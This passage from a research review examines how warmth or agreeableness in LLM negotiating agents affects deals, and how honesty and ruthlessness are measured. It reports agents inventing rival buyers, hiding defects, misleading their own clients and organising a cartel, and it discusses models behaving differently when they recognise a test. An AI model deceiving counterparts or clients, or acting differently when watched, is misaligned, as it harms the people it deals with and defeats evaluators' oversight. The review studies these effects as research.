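The agreeable buyers got little in return. They reached an agreement in 20% of their disputes, while the disagreeable buyers never reached one. All the agreement rates in the study are multiples of ten, so each kind of buyer probably had only about ten disputes. If so, two of the 20 disputes ended in agreement, and chance alone would put both in the same group nearly half the time. The difference in concessions is large, but it may come from equally few conversations.

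Agreeable agents gave way even when no money was at stake. In another task from Han and colleagues, two agents had to agree on the order in which to rescue five artworks from a museum fire. The agreeable agents moved more than twice as far from their original ranking as the disagreeable ones. They also agreed with their partners 90% of the time, compared with 70% for the disagreeable agents. This looks like a general habit of accommodating others, which helps when planning a rescue but loses money when asking for a refund.

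*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of the same kind of dispute, found that agreeableness lowered agents' results. In its scenario, a buyer who had ordered a sports jersey online for a sick nephew argued with the seller over a refund, bad reviews and apologies. The researchers gave every agent a personality and ran 500 disputes with GPT-4o mini and 250 each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They compared the results with up to 248 disputes between people who had taken a personality test.

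In all three models, more agreeable agents got lower scores. Among the people, no personality trait was significantly related to the score. The human sample was about as large as the samples for Claude and Gemini, so its size alone doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that an agreeable person still wants a refund, while a model told that it is "very" trusting may exaggerate the trait.

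In the Claude disputes, agents also scored higher when their opponent was agreeable, so at least part of what the agreeable agent gave up went to the other side. Unlike the warm agents in the MIT competition, agreeable agents didn't make up for this by reaching more deals. Agreeableness had no clear overall effect on whether agents accepted offers or walked away.

The scoring makes these results harder to interpret, though. Kwon and colleagues had found that more agreeable people cared more about apologies, so they made apologies count for more in the goals of more agreeable agents. Some of an agreeable agent's lower score may therefore reflect its goals rather than how it bargained.

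In the same study, the researchers also recorded how often an agent answered a peaceful message with a threat or an appeal to its rights, which is a closer measure of ruthlessness than the score. Agreeable agents did this less often with GPT-4o mini and Claude, but the difference was not significant with Gemini. This modestly supports the idea that a kinder character bargains more decently. However, appealing to one's rights is hardly ruthless, and the measure doesn't include lying.

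Zhou, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *SOTOPIA-S4* that agreeable agents instead scored higher. They simulated job candidates negotiating salary and start date with an AI hiring manager. The two sides divided a fixed total of 8,400 points. Highly agreeable candidates made a deal 95% of the time and averaged about 5,228 points, while disagreeable candidates never made a deal and averaged 4,180.

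Candidates who never made a deal got almost half of the points, which is odd. The evaluation may have scored their last offers rather than anything they won. The deal rates are also puzzling. Zhou and colleagues varied agreeableness and extraversion together, so the overall deal rate should be the same whichever trait is used to group the candidates. If the groups were equal in size, the rate would be 47.5% by agreeableness and 60% by extraversion. Unequal groups could explain this difference, but the points are still not strong evidence that agreeable candidates bargain better. The gap in deal rates, 95% for agreeable candidates and zero for disagreeable ones, is more convincing. It matches the earlier finding that GPT-4o agents with a disagreeable personality accepted a deal in only 1% of negotiations.

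### Why kindness pays in one negotiation and costs in another

| Negotiation | Effect of warmth or agreeableness on reaching a deal | Effect on the agent's own result |
|---|---|---|
| MIT competition, chair | More deals | None clear |
| MIT competition, rental and job | More deals | Better overall, slightly worse in each deal |
| Refund dispute, Han and colleagues | Slightly more, from very few cases | Gave up much more |
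| Jersey dispute, Kwon and colleagues | None clear | Worse |
| Job offer, Zhou and colleagues | Far more deals | Apparently better, but doubtful |

Separating warmth from giving way resolves some of the conflict. An agreeable agent is told to be cooperative and trusting as well as kind, and cooperation and trust will probably lead it to make concessions. The MIT researchers scored warmth and dominance separately, so an agent could score high on warmth without yielding. Therapist 2.0 was told to be as kind as possible and to open with an extreme offer.

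Vaccaro and Curhan, who both worked on the competition, use warmth and dominance to organise older research on people. They link warmth to concern for the other side and dominance to concern for oneself. People tend to treat the two as a trade-off and rarely sustain high levels of both, so when a friendly person gets a worse deal, it is hard to tell whether friendliness or weakness was the cause. An AI agent can hold any combination of the two for a whole negotiation, so researchers can test them separately. Experiments that tell an agent to be agreeable can't separate their effects, because they change both at once.

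The low-agreeableness agents are also an extreme comparison, because nobody would deploy a sales agent with instructions to be harsh, suspicious and hostile. Han and colleagues did not test a buyer with no assigned personality. If such a buyer would have conceded 35% of the refund, then agreeableness increased concessions very little, and most of the gap came from hostility reducing them.

The effect of warmth also depends on what the two sides are bargaining over. Vaccaro and Curhan cite a study by Barry and Friedman in which agreeableness and extraversion were liabilities for people in distributive bargaining but not in integrative bargaining. When there is only a price to settle, everything an agent concedes is a loss. When there are several issues, a friendly conversation can reveal a trade that helps both sides. In the MIT competition, warmth was clearly related to an agent's own result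 only in negotiations with several issues. But the type of bargaining can't explain all the results, since Zhou and colleagues' job offer was purely distributive and the agreeable candidates got hired.

Their success probably depended on the other side's freedom to refuse. In that negotiation, as in the MIT competition, either side could leave without a deal, and warmth made that less likely. Two studies of people that Vaccaro and Curhan cite fit this explanation. Jeong and colleagues found that a warm style led to worse prices in distributive negotiations, while Kopelman and colleagues found that displays of positive emotion helped close deals. Both findings can be true if warmth raises the chance of a sale but lowers the profit on each one. Whether warmth increases total profit then depends on how likely the other side is to leave.

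### The buyer who cannot leave

If the main commercial benefit of warmth is that it keeps people from walking away, there is little reason to be warm to the woman who needs the bicycle by tomorrow, since she can't walk away. Curhan makes a similar point to Walsh, saying that a side with very poor alternatives may stay at the table even when the other is cold or disrespectful. Vaccaro and Curhan also cite an experiment by Sinaceur and Tiedens in which expressing anger won concessions only from people whose alternatives were poor.

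The difference could be large. In an invented example, a buyer with other bicycles to look at accepts $85 from a warm seller 73% of the time and from a cold one 55% of the time. If the seller makes $25 on each sale, warmth is worth 0.18 × $25, or $4.50 per attempt. A buyer who must have a bicycle tonight might accept 95% of the time from the warm seller and 93% from the cold one, which makes warmth worth only 50 cents. An agent rewarded for profit would then have nine times as much reason to be warm to the buyer with other options as to the one who needs a bicycle tonight.

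Warm language loses a model little or no profit, so training for profit might leave it in place even if it earns only an extra 50 cents. A real reluctance to exploit the buyer does reduce profit. If a buyer would pay $95 rather than go without, an agent that refuses to take advantage of this and sells at $85 gives up $10. Training for profit would penalise that restraint most with the most desperate buyers.

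Untrained models may not exploit this kind of power very well. *LLM Rationalis?* compared people with four language models and included six scenarios in which one side had more power. People adapted to the situation, while the models tended to start from the extremes of the possible range of deals regardless of their leverage. An agent like this would push the desperate buyer as hard as any other buyer, but repeated training with a reward for profit could teach it to push her harder.

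Training might also change at what point in a negotiation an agent is warm. Vaccaro and Curhan suggest that warmth could be most useful early, while the two sides build trust, and dominance later, when they have to settle. They cite research in which people who moved from positive to negative emotion won larger concessions than people who were negative throughout. An agent that learned this would congratulate the buyer on her new job, then turn cold once she had explained why she needed the bicycle. The systems that optimise emotional expression already search for such sequences.

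### Instructions, concessions and lies

All of the agents in these studies were instructed to be warm or agreeable, which is a different intervention from fine-tuning. Vaccaro and Curhan also warn that the same personality may appear differently in different models. Nobody knows whether a model fine-tuned for warmth would bargain like Therapist 2.0 or like the buyers who gave up 40% of their refund.

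Giving way seems more likely at first. Therapist 2.0's author told it to protect its own interests, and ordinary warm conversations contain nothing equivalent. A model that learned its warmth from them could easily treat the buyer as another user to please and accept her $75 at once.

The owner wouldn't put up with this for long, and the result would depend on how the company fixed it. If it tells the agent to stay friendly, hold its price and tell the truth, the agent might give something like the warm and honest reply at the start of this report. If it rewards the agent for profit alone, the reward doesn't distinguish between refusing to concede and inventing another customer.

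None of these studies counted how often agents lied. A buyer who keeps asking for 90% of a refund may be telling the truth, and one who settles for 60% may have lied about the product to get that much. So the larger concessions made by agreeable agents don't show that they were more honest, and the success of warm agents in the MIT competition doesn't show that honesty helps negotiators win.

Keeping quiet about the cracked frame gains the owner $25 instead of at most $10, whether the agent is warm or cold. Training the agent on a reward for the owner's gain can therefore stop it from warning the buyer about the crack, even if its language stays just as warm.

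Adding the other side's satisfaction to the reward, as the MIT competition did in its ranking, discourages insults and obvious tricks. It doesn't help here, because the buyer is satisfied when she rides away. A company that wanted to reward disclosure would have to ask her again after she had ridden on the frame for a month.

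## How warmth and ruthlessness are measured

A warm, dishonest agent can do well on several measures, including a buyer's satisfaction on the day of the sale. Researchers who study warmth mostly score a model's wording, while those who study ruthlessness score its questionnaire answers, its choices in games, the prices it gets or whether its messages are true. These measures can give conflicting results for the same agent, so two careful studies could reach opposite conclusions about warmth training.

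### "My friend said"

To check that their training had worked, Ibrahim and colleagues used a score called SocioT Warmth, from *HumT DumT* (2025). It relies on GPT-2, a small and old language model, to estimate how probable a text is after different openings. The warm openings are "My friend said" and the same phrase with lover, mentor or idol. The cold ones are "The stranger said" and its variants with enemy, examiner and dictator. The score is

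warmth = log P(text | warm openings) − log P(text | cold openings)

A reply scores 0 if it is equally probable after both kinds of opening, and log 2, or about 0.69, if it is twice as probable after the warm openings.

The score is easy to compute and repeat, so Ibrahim and colleagues could apply it at every stage of training. But GPT-2 has no information about the bicycle, so the warm honest reply and the warm deceptive one would probably get similar scores. *HumT DumT* also treats an impression of morality as part of warmth, alongside sociability. A high score therefore means that a text resembles what a trusted person would write, and a deceptive negotiator tries to write that way too.

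Warmth here means how language sounds to a reader, so people's ratings are the natural standard, but they are slow to collect. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), 151 people rated 2,500 samples of model behaviour on traits such as verbosity and responsiveness. A group of model judges rated the same behaviour, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with people's. This shows some agreement, but one set of ratings accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other (0.51² ≈ 0.26).

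### Feeling, interpreting and asking

Classifiers trained on people's judgements are cheaper than a panel of raters. Ha and colleagues used classifiers that score a supportive message 0, 1 or 2 on each of the three components of empathy described at the start of this report: emotional reaction, interpretation and exploration (asking questions).

Raising one component often lowered another. Steering Llama towards exploration raised its exploration score by 0.57 and lowered its emotional reaction score by 0.23. In all three models, steering towards exploration lowered both of the other scores, though the drops in Qwen were tiny.

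Telling Llama that it was an empathetic person raised its score for emotional reaction by 0.18 but lowered its scores for interpretation by 0.25 and exploration by 0.11. Averaging the three scores would suggest that the instruction made the model slightly less empathetic. Interpretation is the score closest to cognitive empathy, so the model sounded more sympathetic but showed less of the understanding that a manipulator needs.

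Exploration is hard to interpret in a negotiation. "When do you need the bicycle by?" is a considerate question, but it also lets a seller find out that the buyer can't wait. Therapist 2.0 asked its opponents about their lives to get this kind of information, and it would probably have scored high on a classifier for exploration.

A researcher could also report a large gain in empathy or almost none from the same replies, depending on the scorer. Ha and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge the same replies as the classifier, under the same written rules. The classifier gave Mistral's ordinary replies 0.24 out of 2 for interpretation, while GPT-5-mini gave them 1.75. Strong steering raised Qwen's interpretation score from 0.16 to 0.63 on the classifier, but GPT-5-mini's score hardly moved from 1.77, perhaps because it was already too close to the maximum to rise much.

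Ha and colleagues collected no human ratings of these replies, so it's unclear which scorer was closer to what people would perceive. The classifiers were also trained on peer-support messages from Reddit, so they may not work on haggling.

### Asking the model about itself

The easiest way to look for ruthlessness is to give a model a personality questionnaire. The answers are useful only if they predict what the model does, and the evidence that they do is poor. The unmodified models in the "Dark Triad" study lied far more than their answers about empathy would suggest. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' answers about their personalities were stable but didn't consistently predict their behaviour in tasks.

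One possible reason is that researchers borrowed the questionnaires from human psychology. Contreras tested this by writing 300 items about habits that models have, such as refusing too often or adding unrequested disclaimers, and giving them to 25 models 30 times each. The models answered consistently, but their answers had an average correlation of just 0.09 with people's ratings of their behaviour. Only the items about long-windedness did much better, at 0.40.

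If researchers use model judges to validate a questionnaire that models fill out about themselves, the questionnaire can look more valid than it is. Models' answers about their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings, but at 0.18 with people's ratings.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) suggests that some of the gap may come from the design of earlier studies, which often asked models about broad traits and then tested their behaviour in a separate session. A narrow question in the same conversation might predict behaviour better. For example, a researcher could ask the bicycle agent whether it would invent another customer, then let it negotiate. But the question might also make the agent behave better than it otherwise would, and the paper notes that models already tend to give socially desirable answers.

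Models' explanations of their choices have similar problems. In *When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026), 17 models played the ultimatum game for €40 under instructions that ranged from considerate to ruthlessly selfish. When the models made the offers, their words and choices changed together. The share of fair offers fell from 91% under the most considerate instructions to 17% under the most selfish.

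When the models had to accept or reject an offer of €8, their explanations changed much more than their choices. Across both roles, the share of explanations that mentioned fairness fell from 89% to 9%, while acceptance rose from 69% to 92% at the middle level and then fell to 75%. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the instructions changed the models' reasoning without a matching change in conduct. A simpler possibility is that a generous player accepts to avoid leaving the other with nothing, and a selfish one accepts because €8 is better than nothing. The researchers coded acceptance as the prosocial choice, but in this game acceptance can't distinguish kindness from greed.

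### Thirty-eight games

Economic games measure the choices models make. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including auctions, trust games and several versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, two players cooperate or defect in each of ten rounds by choosing between neutral labels such as J and F. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

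The models had similar scores in games of competition and coordination, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Which company developed a model predicted its cooperation rate better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. Anthropic's four larger models fell between 69% and 71.5%, while its two small ones were near 40%. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 54% and Google's from 8% to 57%.

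Affonso reports that OpenAI's models became less cooperative over time, with cooperation rates falling from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. These are all small models. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so the decline does not hold for every newer OpenAI model.

The last round is the most relevant to selling a bicycle, because the seller will probably never meet the buyer again. Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to round nine, but never in round ten. An average over all ten rounds would hide this difference.

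A cooperation rate also depends on the opponents. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. Against opponents who cooperate in half of the rounds, it would therefore cooperate about

0.5 × 92.8% + 0.5 × 4.5% ≈ 49%

of the time, and against opponents who cooperate in 90% of them, about 84%. The larger models played only against fixed strategies, once each, whereas the smaller ones also played each other. Opponents can't explain the whole gap between developers, since GPT-5 Nano defected almost regardless of what the other player did. But the exact ranking deserves little weight.

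The most cooperative model in these games also lied to a supplier and organised a cartel in Andon Labs' simulations. The cartel is fairly consistent with its cooperation score, because two sellers who both keep their prices high are cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, at their customers' expense. The lie is harder to relate to the games, because the players mostly choose between options and don't haggle in ordinary language. A few of the games involve messages or signals, but Affonso scored those for risk-taking.

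Affonso also argues that cooperative models don't demand less when bargaining, which would make cooperation a poor predictor of how hard an agent bargains. The evidence is weak because it comes from games between the 16 smaller models, none of which cooperated as much as 70% of the time. The same paper reports that Anthropic's models demanded between 32% and 41% in one bargaining game and that OpenAI's newest models demanded more, which suggests the opposite.

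### Thirty questionable tactics

Researchers measure ruthlessness in human negotiators with a questionnaire called the SINS scale, short for "self-reported inappropriate negotiation strategies". It comes from *Extending and testing a five factor model* (Robinson, Lewicki and Donahue, 2000), in which business students rated 30 deceptive tactics on a seven-point scale from appropriate to inappropriate. Their ratings fell into five groups, much as in an earlier study, *Ethical and Unethical Bargaining Tactics* (1998). A blog post by Pollack, a mediator, *How SINS ful Are You?*, lists the groups as traditional competitive bargaining, attacks on an opponent's network, false promises, misrepresentation and inappropriate information gathering.

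A total score on this scale would be misleading because it would combine hard bargaining with deception. Traditional competitive bargaining includes moves such as opening with an extreme offer, which is hard but may be honest. Misrepresentation and false promises are closer to manipulation and ruthlessness. A model that approved of competitive bargaining but condemned misrepresentation and false promises could still be a very decent negotiator.

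The original five groups leave out feigned emotion, the tactic a warm agent is best equipped to use. Other researchers soon added two types of emotional tactic, according to *Ethical Marginal Tactics and Developing the Sins Scale* (2003). *Fifty Shades of Deception* (2018) likewise defines deception in negotiation as covering both facts and emotions, including omissions meant to mislead.

*Lying and Smiling* reports that people considered it more ethically appropriate to mislead someone about their own emotions than about facts. *So You Want Me to Believe You're Happy or Angry?* (Ye, Lelieveld and colleagues, 2023) found that the effects of emotional deception on the other side depend on both the emotions the negotiator feels and those he shows. If model judges have learned people's leniency toward emotional deception, they may overlook the kind of manipulation that warmth training is most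 likely to improve.

A search in late 2026 found no study that gave the SINS questionnaire to a model. However, in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) drew on the work behind the questionnaire to define six kinds of misconduct for a judge to find in agents' transcripts.

*EQ-Negotiator* (2025) comes nearest to testing emotional deception in models. It scores credit negotiators for "false empathy". DeepSeek-7B's score fell from 1.60 to 1.20 when the paper's emotional system guided it, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 0.75 to 0.65. These results suggest that emotional skill need not increase insincerity, but false empathy is hard to judge in a model because nobody can check its feelings. It would be easier to test whether the agent uses sympathy to help make the sale. A researcher could run the same negotiation with and without a reward for a high price,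 and see whether the agent still asks about the buyer's new job when it has nothing to gain by asking.

### Checking messages against the facts

Reading a transcript isn't enough to find lies. Kwon and colleagues, for example, labelled each message in a dispute by the type of move it made. These labels describe conflict well enough, as they were designed to, but they don't measure honesty. Statements of need and concessions counted as cooperative, while threats and appeals to fairness counted as competitive. A buyer would therefore be labelled cooperative for inventing medical bills and competitive for honestly complaining of unfair treatment.

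To measure honesty, a judge needs the facts the agent privately knows. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025) gives a model judge the conversation and the true situation, and the judge marks each of 15 unethical strategies as absent, uncertain or clearly present. Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave their judge both sides' true reservation prices. A judge must also separate lies from mistakes, as MASK does. If the bicycle's owner had wrongly told his agent that he paid $85 for it, the agent would be making a mistake, not lying, when it repeated that figure.

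Even when the facts are available, the measured rate of misconduct depends on what counts as misconduct. Pan and colleagues had agents bargain in seven games, one of them a bicycle sale. With the instructions written out in advance, a judge found misconduct towards the other side in 2.6% of cases. The monitor in *Thinking Out Loud*, described at the start of this report, flagged at least 83 deceptive events per 100 negotiations. The two studies used different agents and tasks, and they also used different definitions. Pan and colleagues counted inventing rival buyers as misconduct, but they considered it a bargaining strategy when an agent presented its client's flexible target as a fixed limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues would count that as dishonest. In one of Pan and colleagues' runs, the agent called the target "non-negotiable" even though the client had told it not to invent a stricter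 limit.

### One transcript, 20 claims

Suppose the bicycle has a sound frame and the agent sells it for $85 in a long, friendly conversation. The agent makes 20 checkable claims. Seventeen are true, including those about the frame's size and the brakes' age. The other three are false: that the owner paid $85, that he can't go below $84, and that another customer is coming tonight. The questionnaire and tone scores below are invented.

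| Measure | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with "I would never lie to get a better price" | 5 out of 5 | An honest agent |
| Judge of tone | 9 out of 10 for warmth | A kind agent |
| Seller's share of the surplus | 62.5% | A firm but ordinary bargainer |
| False claims among checkable claims | 3 out of 20, or 15% | A deceptive agent |

The lie rate is the only one of these measures that detects the deception, but it depends on how many claims the agent makes. In the same transcript, three of the agent's 20 claims are lies, a rate of 15% per claim, while the share of negotiations containing a lie is 100%, since the only negotiation contains one. If the agent added ten true remarks about the gears, the rate per claim would fall to 10% without making the buyer any better off. Warmth training could instead raise the rate, since Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models wrote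 shorter replies. If the agent made only 12 claims, the same three lies would give a rate of 25%. Anyone comparing a warm model with a no-tone control should therefore also count lies per negotiation.

One transcript is also a small sample. If three of its 20 claims are false, a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate of false claims runs from about 5% to 36%. Even that assumes the claims are independent, and lies in a single conversation often aren't, since an agent that has invented a rival buyer may then have to invent other details, such as when the buyer will arrive.

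A lie rate also counts every lie equally, however serious, and misses omissions. Suppose instead that the frame is cracked, and the agent makes 20 true claims but never mentions the crack. Its lie rate is zero, yet a buyer who pays $85 loses $15. To catch omissions, a checker would have to list the facts the buyer needs and count how many the agent left out.

### Does a friendly lie look less like a lie?

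If a model judge is less likely to detect lies in warm language, warmth training will seem to improve honesty. Suppose a warm model and its no-tone control each tell 20 lies in 100 negotiations. If the judge detects 90% of the control's lies and 60% of the warm model's, it will report 18 lies for the control and 12 for the warm model. The researchers would conclude that warmth had cut lying by a third, when it had only made the lies harder for the judge to detect. The bias could also go the other way if the judge were more likely to flag lies told with a pretence of candour, as in the warm bicycle reply.

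The search found no study that tests this directly on negotiations. Such a study would be easy to run, because researchers could give the judge pairs of messages with the same lies but different tones, like the two deceptive replies in the first section. They could also have one model turn the conversation into a bare list of claims and a second model check the list against the facts. The second model would never read the friendly wording, though the first might still miss something because of it.

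Hard bargaining may also distort honesty ratings. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a model for profit, their judge rated it less honest. In the example they print, however, the trained model's messages were nearly the same bland pleasantries as before, while its offers had become more extreme. If that example is typical, the judge may have lowered its ratings for tough offers as well as misleading words.

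### When the conditions of the test change the conduct

Some models recognise that they are in a simulation, as several of Andon Labs' did, and may behave differently because of it. If a model recognises a share *p* of its tests, then

measured lie rate = *p* × rate when it recognises a test + (1 − *p*) × rate when it doesn't

A model might lie in 5% of the negotiations it recognises as tests and 30% of the others. If it recognises 60% of them, researchers will measure a rate of 15%, half of what a real buyer would face. If warmth training raised the share it recognises to 80% and changed nothing else, the measured rate would fall to 10%, and the warm model would look more honest than its control. If a model instead treated simulations as games and lied more freely in them, the measured rate would be too high. Researchers can reduce the problem by recording how often each model remarks that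 it's being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Smaller changes to the setting can also matter. Pan and colleagues ran the same games with the client available to answer questions during the negotiation. Misconduct towards the other side rose from 2.6% to 5.5%, and in 14.3% of cases the agent also misled or wrongly pressured its own client. Baseless claims of urgency, such as a threat to turn to other buyers, rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. Misconduct towards the other side rose to 3.7% even when a simulated client only ever replied "I'll leave it to you".

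Pan and colleagues attribute much of the misconduct to the client's presence alone. But when a client was present, the agent had to ask for his preferences instead of getting them in its instructions. If the client answered every question with "I'll leave it to you", the agent apparently never learned them. Some of the extra false statements may therefore be mistakes by a poorly informed agent. The most common kind of misconduct towards the other side, inaccuracy about the state of the negotiation, could easily be unintentional.

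### Too clumsy to exploit anyone

A model that takes little from the other side may be considerate or bad at bargaining, and price alone is not enough to tell which. The better-informed agents that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested were bad at bargaining, since they tried to mislead the other side and still got the smaller share. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, got just 29% of the surplus as the better-informed seller, even though it scored only 1.09 out of 4 for honesty.

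A model that sells at modest prices may lack negotiating skill rather than have scruples, and training can supply that skill. Miceli-Barone and colleagues took a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, whose prices had been modest, and rewarded it only for its share of the surplus. Trained as a seller, it raised the price by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the training algorithm, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72 points. With one of the algorithms, the average price was higher than the most the buyer should have been willing to pay.

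Average profits can also hide differences between models. Miceli-Barone and colleagues plotted five models' honesty against their average share of the surplus, and all the shares were close to half. Each model was bargaining against a copy of itself, and the two copies divided the surplus between them, so their average share was half whenever they made a deal. The plot therefore can't show whether dishonesty increases a model's profit.

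Models may also fail to exploit people because they don't find out enough about them. *LLM Rationalis?* reports that 30% of the strategies people used involved active listening and empathetic questions, compared with less than 5% for every model tested. For example, an agent selling a bicycle can't take advantage of the buyer's deadline if it never asks when she needs the bicycle. If warmth training teaches the agent to ask, it may start exploiting the deadline. A fairer test would include the deadline in every agent's instructions, so that the agents differ only in how they use it.
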